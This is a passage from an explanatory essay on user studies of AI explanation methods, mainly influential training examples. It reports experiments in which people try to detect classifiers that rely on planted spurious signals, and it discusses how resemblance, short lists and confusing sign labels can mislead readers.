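| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

With influential reviews alone, the students mostly gave up early, probably because a film review can contain hundreds of words and nothing in the list pointed to the planted word. The four children in Koh and Liang's example were easier to spot because each patient's record had a labelled entry for age. With only nine students, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could be due to chance, but the result for plain lists was far worse than either.

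Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants assessed classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted signal such as a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on such signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

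| Display | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who had not been warned became more doubtful about the faulty model when they saw the influential images, but they became equally doubtful about the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected faulty models only when they had been warned and also saw the display of concepts.

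Medians on a five-point scale could hide small differences. The study also calculated influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the original, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. A more accurate list might have worked better, but practitioners with large networks often have to accept similar approximations.

More recent experiments seem to have tested other kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only an AI's advice, and others saw the advice with one of four kinds of explanation, including similar examples. Explanations of what would have changed the AI's decision improved overall accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. Making better decisions with an AI's help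 is also a different skill from predicting or correcting the AI.

Explanations also often fail to improve simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. The explanations didn't help them predict the model's output for new texts, even when the model was linear, and their accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

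A fair test of influence pictures needs several comparison groups. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people predicted a classifier less well after seeing uninformative explanations than after seeing none. Influential examples could therefore help people more than random ones without helping more than no examples, so the test needs a group for each. A third group could see the nearest training examples, which would show whether influence scores add anything to a similarity search. Running the test with both people and language models, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did, would also show whether language models give the same results as people.

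### Convincing resemblance

A training image that looks like the test image seems like a good explanation, whether or not it affected the prediction. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that example-based explanations often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even when those were wrong. Cau and Spano cite a stock trading experiment in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when they saw examples than when they saw important features or rules.

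In Adebayo and colleagues' medical classifiers, a larger share of the top-ranked training images came from the test image's own class when the model relied on a planted signal. The signal appeared in only one class, so it probably made that class's images look more alike to the model. A reader who takes matching labels as a sign of quality would therefore trust the faulty model more.

Highlighting the influential parts of each training example draws attention away from overall resemblance, and the experiment with film reviews gives some evidence that this helps. Adebayo and colleagues also recommend choosing a test input that contains the suspected signal. With such an input, more of the top training images contained the signal when the model relied on it. This can't help people who don't know what to suspect, such as the participants who received no warning.

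A display could also show the nearest training examples beside the influential ones. If the two lists are nearly identical, resemblance alone could explain why the influential examples look convincing.

### Short lists

A list of five examples suggests that a prediction has about five causes, although thousands of tiny scores can together outweigh the top few.

The display could state what percentage of the total positive influence the list contains, or include a histogram as LLM Attributor does. Simply making the list longer could slow people's responses and lower their satisfaction, as larger explanations did in a study of 100 people described in the 2025 review.

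Choosing varied examples, as Tailor and colleagues do with InfoGain, makes better use of limited space. Their methods also performed competitively at selecting small training sets, but that test didn't involve people, so it doesn't show whether varied lists help readers judge how many causes a prediction has.

### Reversed signs

Someone used to Guo and colleagues' sign convention could easily delete examples from the wrong end of a list that uses the opposite convention, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does.

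The word "harmful" can also mislead, because it suggests that the example should be deleted. Deleting the three "harmful" children's records from the hospital data would have left only one child's, when the model had already seen too few children.

A clearer label would name the output and the direction, such as "pushed the model towards 'will return to hospital'". A separate note could show whether that output was correct. No experiment seems to have tested whether such labels prevent mistakes, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could give people the same list with different labels and ask how removing the top example and retraining the model would change the prediction.
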